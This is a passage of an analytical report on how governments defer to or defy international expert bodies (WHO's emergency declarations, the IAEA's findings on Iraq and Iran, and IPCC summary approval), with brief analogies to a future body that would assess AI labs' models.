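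After the declaration, the response grew quickly. The UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, and the United States sent troops to build treatment centres. It is hard to say how much of this was deference to WHO, because deaths were rising rapidly and the disease had begun to reach other continents.

WHO advised against general travel bans, but Stocking's panel found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. The United States did not impose a ban, and the physician Céline Gounder points out that its government and its public health agency agreed with WHO.

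A committee that expects governments to ignore its advice may also change its finding. After Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the Emergency Committee did not recommend a declaration until its fourth meeting, in July 2019. After the third meeting, its acting chair explained that a declaration could lead to travel and trade restrictions that would hurt the country while bringing little benefit. But whether other governments would overreact has no bearing on whether the disease was dangerous. The committee withheld a finding because it did not trust governments to respond well, and anyone who noticed this had a reason to take its next "not an emergency" less seriously.

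### COVID-19 in January 2020

The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had reported more than 500 cases. Its members were almost evenly divided. Some thought it was too early for a declaration and complained that the system was "restrictive and binary", since WHO could declare a full emergency or nothing. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, did not declare an emergency. The committee met again a week later and agreed that there was one. Tedros declared it on 30 January, when there were 82 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China.

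An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. But the panel attributed more of the damage to what happened afterwards. Many governments waited through February to see how the disease developed and began to act in earnest only in March, around the time Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic. The formal declaration had produced much less action, even though it had legal meaning under the regulations and the word "pandemic" did not.

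Few governments said that WHO's finding was wrong, but many did little about it. One reason may have been that the declaration didn't indicate how bad things could get. WHO had used the same label for a mild influenza virus and for an Ebola epidemic confined mostly to three countries.

The committee had also advised against restricting travel or trade. On 31 January, one day after the declaration, the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 states had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with travel, and others had imposed such measures without reporting them. By 20 April, according to the UN's tourism agency, every destination worldwide had some travel restriction. The later restrictions are weaker evidence of defiance, because the situation had changed so much since January.

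It isn't clear that the advice was right. One modelling study in *Science* estimated that restrictions on travel from China had greatly reduced exported cases at first, but would do little to change the course of the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home. Khabook similarly notes that in studies of past outbreaks, travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease without preventing it. A delay of several weeks could be very valuable to an official with no stockpiled supplies and no tests. New Zealand closed its border, eliminated the virus for long periods and vaccinated most of its people before it spread widely, though few countries are remote islands with so few points of entry.

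The travel advice eventually damaged WHO's overall standing. When President Donald Trump suspended American funding in April 2020, he cited WHO's opposition to travel restrictions and accused it of covering up for China. WHO had publicly praised China's openness while Chinese authorities were withholding information. WHO officials may have thought praise was necessary to secure China's cooperation, since WHO could not enter the country without permission. But anyone who already suspected WHO of favouring China could treat the praise, the week's delay and the travel advice as evidence of that bias.

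### Mpox in 2022

In 2022, Tedros faced another divided committee and made the opposite choice. Mpox, a viral disease, had begun to spread in countries where it was previously rare, mostly among men who have sex with men. In June, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later, with more than 16,000 cases reported from 75 countries, Tedros declared an emergency, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

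The regulations allow this because the committee only advises. WHO also published both sides' arguments. Opponents pointed out that few people had died and that the disease had not spread much beyond one group, which might face stigma. Supporters replied that the outbreak met the definition of an emergency. Much of the disagreement was about whether a declaration would do more good than harm, and the committee members' medical expertise could not settle that.

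On the expertise account, such an open split should have reduced deference, but there was little sign that it did. The United States declared its own emergency twelve days after WHO did, and few governments restricted travel. This was an easy test of deference, though, because the United States already had thousands of cases and too little vaccine, so it had its own reasons to act, and WHO asked little of countries without cases.

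WHO ended the mpox emergency in May 2023, after cases had fallen sharply. It is unclear how much the declaration contributed, because many men at risk had changed their behaviour or sought vaccination. This makes it hard to tell whether Tedros or the nine opponents of the declaration judged better. When another strain spread in Central Africa in August 2024, the committee supported declaring a second mpox emergency, which lasted until September 2025.

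### A new tier and the loss of the United States

After COVID-19, governments negotiated changes to the regulations and adopted them by consensus in June 2024. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four further conditions, or in the case of the first three be at high risk of meeting them:

- It has spread widely to and within multiple states.
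- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The definition gives legal meaning to "pandemic", the word that governments had responded to in March 2020. It also includes severity, which might have avoided some of the argument over H1N1. Because the new tier is above the existing one, it does less to address the concerns of committee members who found the system too binary in January 2020 and wanted a way to raise the alarm before they were sure of an emergency. Stocking's panel had already recommended an intermediate level in 2015. The fourth condition is again partly a judgment about what governments should do.

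The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most states. South Centre (2025), a research organisation set up by developing countries, explains that they bind every state that doesn't reject them in time, unlike a treaty that needs ratification. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, 2025). Italy also rejected them, according to the Italian news agency 9Colonne, and South Centre mentions a few other countries that did, most of them citing national sovereignty.

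The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments could undermine the country's right to set its own health policy. The text of the amendments gives this argument little support, since it explicitly recognises that right and still describes WHO's recommendations as non-binding. But non-binding advice can have real effects. Khabook points to research showing that during COVID-19, governments cited WHO's declaration in emergency decrees and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. Governments that object to foreign experts influencing their courts are therefore right that this can happen, even if WHO cannot give them orders.

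By then the United States was already leaving WHO. Trump had first given notice in July 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office in January 2021. Trump restarted the process when he returned to office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His 2025 order cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and the size of the American contribution.

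The first three complaints fit a procedural or track-record account. But Biden and Trump reached opposite conclusions from almost the same record, and the country's interest in early warning of epidemics had not changed between them. WHO's mistakes strengthened its opponents' case, but they cannot by themselves explain the withdrawal. Views about international institutions, and about who should pay for them, must have mattered too.

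### Ebola in 2026

The amended regulations had their first test in May 2026. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri by then, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected. Tedros ruled that it was not a pandemic emergency.

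This was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee, Tedros told reporters (WHO, 2026). Both affected governments had agreed, and under the regulations the Director-General then asks the committee about recommendations. But the regulations also require the Director-General to consider the committee's advice before making the finding, so a strict reader could object. The objection had no practical effect, because the committee met two days later and agreed with Tedros. Later events also justified the early warning. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that by 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. The emergency was still in force later that month.

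Tedros therefore avoided the delay of 2014, but governments followed the advice no better than before. In the declaration, WHO told countries not to restrict travel or trade and said such measures "have no basis in science". The next day, an American order took effect barring entry to certain non-citizens who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days (CDC, *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*). Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries, linking the decision to the football World Cup. In July it went further and refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to The News International's *Canada bars entry to recent Congo travelers despite UN guidance* (2026).

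These governments accepted that the outbreak was dangerous, since their restrictions made no sense otherwise. But they have their own public health agencies and may have reached that conclusion without deferring to WHO. The American reversal since 2014 is more revealing. WHO gave similar advice both times, and the diseases were similar, with no approved vaccine for either at the time. The earlier outbreak had reached more countries and infected more than 28,000 people. The main change was in the American government and its attitude to WHO and to borders.

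WHO had also claimed more than the evidence could support when it said that travel bans have no basis in science. It is reasonable to say that bans do more harm than good, but this is a judgment that weighs a delay in the spread of disease against damage to trade, aid and future reporting, and WHO presented it as a scientific finding. Five days later, after hearing from the committee, WHO was more careful. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) says only that flight suspensions and entry bans are not recommended "at the time".

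Uganda's experience shows that a country can face restrictions even when it reports honestly. In June, Tedros visited Kampala and asked other governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda, arguing that it had been open about its cases and that the restrictions were hurting its economy without doing much to stop the disease (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). Uganda ended its outbreak in August after 20 confirmed cases. In October, it barred travellers who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from transiting. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that two such travellers had tested positive after reaching Nigeria and Kenya.

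A lab deciding whether to report a worrying test result to an international body would face a choice like Uganda's in May. Even if it trusted the body's scientists completely, it might stay silent because the body could not control what other governments did with the news.

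## The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings on Iraq and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It has a treaty right to inspect nuclear sites in most of the world, whereas the World Health Organization needs a government's permission to enter a country with an outbreak. IAEA inspectors can therefore collect evidence that contradicts a government's own account. In 2003 they correctly disputed the American account of Iraq's nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. In June 2025 the agency's governing board voted that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel bombed Iran the next day, and Iran now keeps inspectors away from nearly all of its nuclear sites.

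### How evidence becomes a finding

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a state with such an agreement must declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials, along with the facilities that handle them.

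Inspectors then check the declaration. They measure the material, go through the plant's records, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved anything. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories search for particles of processed uranium. They visit more often where the material is more dangerous. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

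In practice, a basic safeguards agreement gives inspectors access only to places the state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency responded by drafting an "additional protocol", a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and has twice stopped applying it. The agency can also request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, and if the state refuses, the matter can go to the UN Security Council.

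When inspectors find something that does not match a state's declaration, they ask the state to explain. If its answers are inadequate, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Under the agency's statute, the Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance the Board "finds to have occurred" and reports the state to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

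Technical judgment ends with the Director General's report, and the Board's vote is a decision by governments. The wording of the IAEA's June 2025 resolution on Iran, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), distinguishes between the two. The Board "notes" the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, then "finds" that Iran's failure to cooperate amounts to non-compliance and raises questions for the Security Council. A chemist can determine whether uranium particles are man-made, but diplomats acting on their governments' instructions decide the legal question of whether years of evasive answers amount to non-compliance.

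The timing of these votes shows how much they depend on diplomacy. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, described Iran's early breaches in November 2003. The Board did not call them non-compliance until September 2005, after European governments had spent two years negotiating with Iran and ElBaradei had reported that Iran had corrected the breaches. Between 2020 and 2024, the Board passed five resolutions about uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites without a formal finding of non-compliance. When it did make one, it waited another 15 months to tell the Security Council, although the governments behind the resolution called that step mandatory in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said they had wanted to give Iran time to change course. The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, but it also gives the accused state grounds for regarding the finding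 as a bargaining tool.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after almost four years away. The Security Council had given Iraq a last chance to prove that it had disarmed, and had ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The IAEA handled the nuclear questions, while a separate UN team looked for chemical and biological weapons.

The American case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme relied heavily on two claims. One was that thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The inspectors examined designs and purchase records, interviewed Iraqi engineers, and concluded that Iraq's explanation was correct. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy had already reached the same conclusion, but most American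 intelligence agencies had overruled them.

The other claim was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The United States gave the IAEA the supporting documents in February 2003. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, as VOA reported, and found obvious errors. One letter dated 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that independent experts had also examined the documents.

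On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" (text in Dawn, *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*). According to the United Nations record, he added that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

Within four days, American intelligence officials had privately accepted part of this. The CIA memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) states that the agency did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion about the documents. In public, the government conceded much less. According to Democracy Now!'s *US UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003), Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes at the same Security Council meeting, after ElBaradei had rejected it. On 16 March, four days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney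 said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated what Iraq was doing.

Cheney was arguing from the agency's track record, and reasonably so, since it had missed Iraq's programme before 1991. But after the Gulf War its inspectors uncovered and dismantled that programme, and in 2003 they could go to places that had been closed to them in the 1980s. When a body has gained stronger powers, its earlier record is poor evidence of how it will perform.

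After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It judged that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets and found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. A British inquiry the same year defended separate intelligence that Iraqi officials had shown interest in African uranium, but not the documents.

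Few findings about danger are tested so clearly. The United States, the government that most needed the IAEA to be wrong, rejected the agency's reassurance about Iraq, occupied the country and searched it with its own teams.

### Whether the agency's standing rose

If the track-record account is right, governments should have deferred to the IAEA more after 2004, and some evidence suggests they did. The agency and ElBaradei shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. The United States tried to prevent ElBaradei from serving a third term but gave up after finding too little support. In February 2006, the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour.

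The clearest sign of trust in the IAEA came in 2015, when Iran made a nuclear deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Governments that distrusted one another let the end of sanctions depend on what inspectors found. The Security Council agreed that its sanctions on Iran would legally end once it received an IAEA report that Iran had taken the promised steps. This happened as planned in January 2016.

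It is hard to know how much Iraq had to do with this. No other organisation had inspectors in Iran, and the larger powers could compare the agency's reports with their own intelligence. In Washington, where the lesson of Iraq should have been most obvious, attitudes appeared to depend on what the agency found. The Bush administration, which had dismissed ElBaradei on Iraq, relied on his reports about Iran's breaches. Around the same time, according to the *Washington Post*, it was listening to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, hoping to find something to use against him.

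The 2015 deal also showed that a favourable finding could give a state little protection. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran lost much of what it had been promised in return for its commitments, although the IAEA and the other parties reported until July 2019 that it was keeping them. Trump objected mainly to the terms of the deal, so he could have accepted every finding and still withdrawn.

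### The 2025 report on Iran and the vote

The investigation that led to the June 2025 vote began in 2019. The agency asked Iran about four places that Iran had never declared, and inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three of them (IAEA, 2025). In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, which Director General Rafael Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes the agency's findings site by site. The agency judged that in 2003 Iranians at one site had used uranium metal to make neutron sources, which help to start the chain reaction in a bomb. They had tested explosives for a bomb at a second site and converted uranium at a third. Equipment and material from the old programme had then sat in shipping containers at an open-air warehouse until 2018, and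 the agency did not know where they had gone. Iran had cleaned up the sites and given false explanations. It had also obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask.

Nearly all of this concerned the past. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises the agency's conclusion that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear programme. But Grossi also said he could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The two statements are compatible because a safeguards agreement puts the burden of proof on the state. Anyone who heard only the second could easily have thought that inspectors had found Iran building a bomb.

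Specialists who agreed that Iran had broken its obligations disagreed about what to do next. Albright and his co-authors wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council and the Europeans to bring back UN sanctions. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association thought Iran should answer for its violations but warned that a vote could wreck the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States. They disagreed about diplomacy, so more uranium samples could not have settled the dispute.

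The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. It has voted on Iran several times since, and DW, JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution* and The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* reported these counts:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
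|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information about the uranium stockpile and bombed sites |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Demanded a complete account of nuclear material, and access to verify it |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The same countries cast the last three votes, because the Board's membership changes each September, after its General Conference. Over those ten months, support grew by four votes and abstentions fell by four, while inspectors had less and less access. Some governments may have concluded that Iran's refusal was itself suspicious, although pressure from the four Western sponsors could also explain the shift.

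Russia and China opposed all four resolutions, although both had voted to report Iran in 2006. The agency's evidence about Iran's past weapons work had become stronger since then, so the evidence cannot explain the change. Both countries' relations with the West had become much worse, and both blamed the United States for destroying the 2015 deal.

### The strikes and the end of inspections

Iran responded to the June 2025 vote by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel began bombing the next morning, the day inspectors were due to visit the plant, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had given the order to prepare the attack in November 2024, so the vote can't have prompted Israel's decision to act, though it may have made the attack easier to justify.

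The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but by then Britain, France and Germany had moved to restore UN sanctions. The 2015 deal allowed any participant to complain that Iran was seriously breaking its terms. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, and the sanctions came back on 27 September.

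This "snapback" required a complaint from a government, not an IAEA finding. Much of the evidence came from inspectors, who had recorded Iran enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits. But Iran, Russia and China say the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to invoke the snapback. At a UN Security Council meeting, China maintained that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025. A trigger that depended on an IAEA finding would have avoided the argument over who could complain, though Iran would probably have disputed the finding instead.

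Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day of the Board's November 2025 vote. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, and inspectors have since visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power station. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss resuming inspections under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States and its three European partners replied that there was no technical obstacle to inspection and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

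### Iran's charge of bias

Iran's accusations against the agency vary in strength. In a 2024 letter, Iran said the IAEA was relying on unreliable information and fake documents from Israel. The agency can answer that its own inspectors collected the uranium particles. It has also dropped questions when it received a plausible answer, as it did in 2023 after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at one of the three sites. The agency's handling of the Niger documents is further evidence that it does not accept whatever a powerful government gives it.

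Iran also calls the Board's resolutions political, and this complaint is stronger. The United States helped draft the finding of non-compliance and bombed Iran ten days after the vote. No court would let a party to a dispute be one of the judges. Under the procedural account, Iran therefore has more reason to accept Grossi's reports than the Board's votes. But it rejects both, perhaps partly because the inspectors and the Board share the agency's name.

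Iranian officials have also blamed the agency for providing a justification for the bombing, according to The Jerusalem Post. Grossi told CNN a few days after the strikes began that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He had already reminded the Board of earlier IAEA resolutions declaring that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Iran was not satisfied and proposed a new resolution to ban such attacks. Nuclear Engineering International reports an Iranian official's claim that the United States threatened to cut the agency's funding if the resolution passed. The claim comes from one side of the war, but such a threat would matter because the United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

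Grossi maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran replies that the agreement contains no rules for wartime. In November 2026 its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the lack of inspections reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The agency appears to be right about the law, since a state could otherwise escape inspection whenever it faced a threat.

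But Iran has a practical reason for refusing that does not depend on bias. An accurate report on where it keeps its enriched uranium would help anyone planning to bomb it. In one letter, Iran asked the agency to ensure that nobody misuses information about its programme and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for such information. Inspectors can keep their notes confidential, but they cannot promise that Iran's enemies will never see them or that the bombing is over.

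### What a right of access adds

The IAEA's right of access gives it two advantages over a body that relies on voluntary access. It can gather its own evidence, which let it contradict the United States in 2003 and Iran in 2025. A state that refuses to cooperate also breaks an obligation, so the IAEA's Board can make a finding about the refusal itself. The Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate, without having to prove that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon. It found separately that the agency could not rule out diversion. Outsiders who test an AI lab's models mostly rely on voluntary access, so a lab's refusal may look suspicious but usually breaks no rule.

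Neither advantage gets inspectors into sites that a state has closed to them, and what they know soon goes out of date. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough, if enriched further, for about ten bombs. A year later, Grossi reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that he could give no information about the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Commercial satellite images had shown vehicles near the tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant was.

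Other governments then have to rely on countries with spies. In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA soon said the same. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between enemies usually is, because both sides had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. The US could use it to suggest to Americans that the 2025 strikes had worked, and Iran could use it to suggest to everyone else that it was innocent.

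A state can also end its obligations by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iranian lawmakers have said that leaving is an option, according to Iran International. The Security Council is supposed to deter withdrawal, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered new penalties unlikely after the September referral because Russia and China can veto them.

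Iran accepted its most extensive inspections between 2016 and 2021, under a deal that offered relief from sanctions. It cut them back in 2021, nearly three years after the United States announced that it would reimpose its own sanctions. An Iranian official deciding whether to readmit inspectors now would also know that Iraq was invaded after readmitting them, and that North Korea expelled them without being invaded. North Korea had other protection, including artillery within range of Seoul, so the comparison does not prove that expelling inspectors is safe. But the IAEA cannot offer Iran security or sanctions relief in exchange for access. The United States is among the governments that could, but it has also bombed Iran.

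## The climate and ozone assessments

Iran could not stop the IAEA's Board from ruling against it. Governments have far more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because they approve every sentence of the summary that most people read. The panels that advise governments on the ozone layer have no such approval step, but they include engineers who work for the companies that make and use the chemicals in question. In a rare move, one company agreed to stop making a profitable product within days of a scientific report against it.

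### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Its authors assess published research, and the IPCC does none of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it. The "Panel" is the member governments, which meet in plenary sessions and try to decide everything by consensus.

The plenary decides whether to write a report and settles its outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and each working group's bureau, a committee that governments elect, chooses the authors. Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2013), the bureau should seek a range of scientific views and a mix of countries, normally including at least two authors from developing countries. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors, who did not write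 the chapter, oversee the authors' response to the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. The last assessment had 782 authors and received almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* (Kenny and Geese, 2025).

Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, which means they consider them balanced and complete but have not argued over each line. They "approve" the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line. *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation, describes the process. Staff project a sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and authors on the podium say whether each change fits the underlying chapter. If the delegates can't agree, some of them leave the room with the authors to look for other wording. A session usually lasts about five days and often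 runs through the final night. In March 2023, delegates worked around the clock from Friday until Sunday evening (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023)).

Many of the arguments are about degrees of certainty, for which the IPCC has a fixed vocabulary. Authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how far the studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. This calibrated language lets the IPCC report a worrying possibility before it is sure, which members of WHO's committee on COVID-19 could not do in January 2020.

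It also makes attempts to weaken a finding easy to see. In 2007, the draft said that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the recent warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing or qualifying "very". Removing it would have lowered the minimum probability from 90% to 66%. The authors could point to a chapter that supported the higher figure, and "very likely" stayed. They did not always win, though, and at another session that year, one author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the certainty of a different statement.

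### Whether approval binds governments

The main argument for this laborious procedure is that a government can't easily dispute a text it has approved. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, explains that the procedure makes states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the summary. A delegation can object, but it has to do so in front of the others. In 1995, Saudi Arabia held up the physical science summary with repeated objections, then withdrew one when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

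Findings that some governments oppose can survive the approval process. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, the report's authors had heard rumours of the objection and prepared for it. The passage was reportedly the last that governments approved, but it stayed in. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) found in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* that the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

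Approval has less influence on what governments do afterwards. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings, and two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report at a UN climate summit. Even in countries that support the IPCC, its findings may not reach many people beyond the delegates. Kenny and Geese asked 100 British members of parliament when global emissions would have to peak to keep warming to 1.5°C, a finding that had made headlines the year before. Just under 15% chose the right answer, 2025, from six options, which is no better than random guessing. The survey excluded ministers, who might have done better.

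Critics of approval worry more about what happens to the text. The worst case was the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, whose draft grouped countries by income and showed how their emissions had grown. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and some developing countries feared that others would use these categories to demand more of them. After three days of talks, delegates deleted the figures and the accompanying paragraphs. Mach and colleagues found that a section on international cooperation also shrank by 66%. The material remained in the full report, and some authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, but far fewer people read either than read the summary.

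Governments can also obscure a message by adding to it. The 2022 summary on the same subject grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. *The Politics of Approval* counts seven times that Saudi Arabia tried to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions, which would have limited those sentences to emissions that are not captured.

Mach and colleagues offer the best evidence that such cases are exceptional. They classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts and found that the authors had made 598 of them before the session began, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Delegates' changes more often concerned policy relevance or added examples. But counting revisions gives the loss of a key figure the same weight as the correction of a phrase, and several of the researchers had helped run the working group that produced the summary.

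The procedure is also less equal than it looks. About 100 governments attend an approval session, but only about 30 take much part. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the last two sets of summaries. Many poorer countries send a single delegate, who has to miss some meetings when several are held at the same time. On the procedural account, a government that could not follow the discussion has less reason to accept the result, even if it formally agreed to it.

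Delegates have mostly left findings about the atmosphere intact and have made the heaviest cuts to text that sorted countries into groups. A ruling that a particular lab's model is dangerous would be closer to those groupings, because everyone would know which country it hurt. If an AI body needed consensus to publish its summary, the lab's home state could block it.

### The glacier error and the reforms

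The IPCC's most notorious mistake was in a chapter that governments had accepted without going through it line by line. Its 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers that large would take far longer to melt. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not properly follow up. The claim never reached the Summary for Policymakers.

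In November 2009, India's environment ministry published a paper disputing that the glaciers were retreating so rapidly. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error two months later. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said his country could not rely on the IPCC alone. This episode fits the expertise account well, because a government with its own glaciologists knew better than the international body on this point.

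The error became public soon after hackers released emails between climate scientists. Inquiries found no fabricated data but criticised a lack of openness. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how the emails added to existing distrust of the IPCC, and how the error and the emails together led it to change its procedures. The IPCC first invited a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, which reported at the end of August 2010 (Hicks and Ward).

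The review concluded that the IPCC's process had been successful overall, but it found weaknesses well beyond the one date. Review editors did not always make sure that authors addressed critical comments. Authors did not always follow the rules for using unpublished sources, and some expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy and had been slow to respond to reports of errors.

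Governments adopted most of the main reforms over the next two years. They created a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for investigating possible errors, and the IPCC issued new guidance on expressing uncertainty. At a meeting in Kampala, governments revised the rules for reviewing drafts and approving summaries (IPCC 2011).

Governments still drew on the IPCC's next assessment when they negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015, so this very visible mistake did not do the lasting damage that a simple version of the track-record account would predict. The reforms may have helped, but it probably mattered more that the error did not affect the central findings, which many independent lines of evidence supported. A young AI body that made a comparable mistake in one of its first rulings would have no such set of well-supported findings to rely on.

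### The timetable dispute and the American withdrawal

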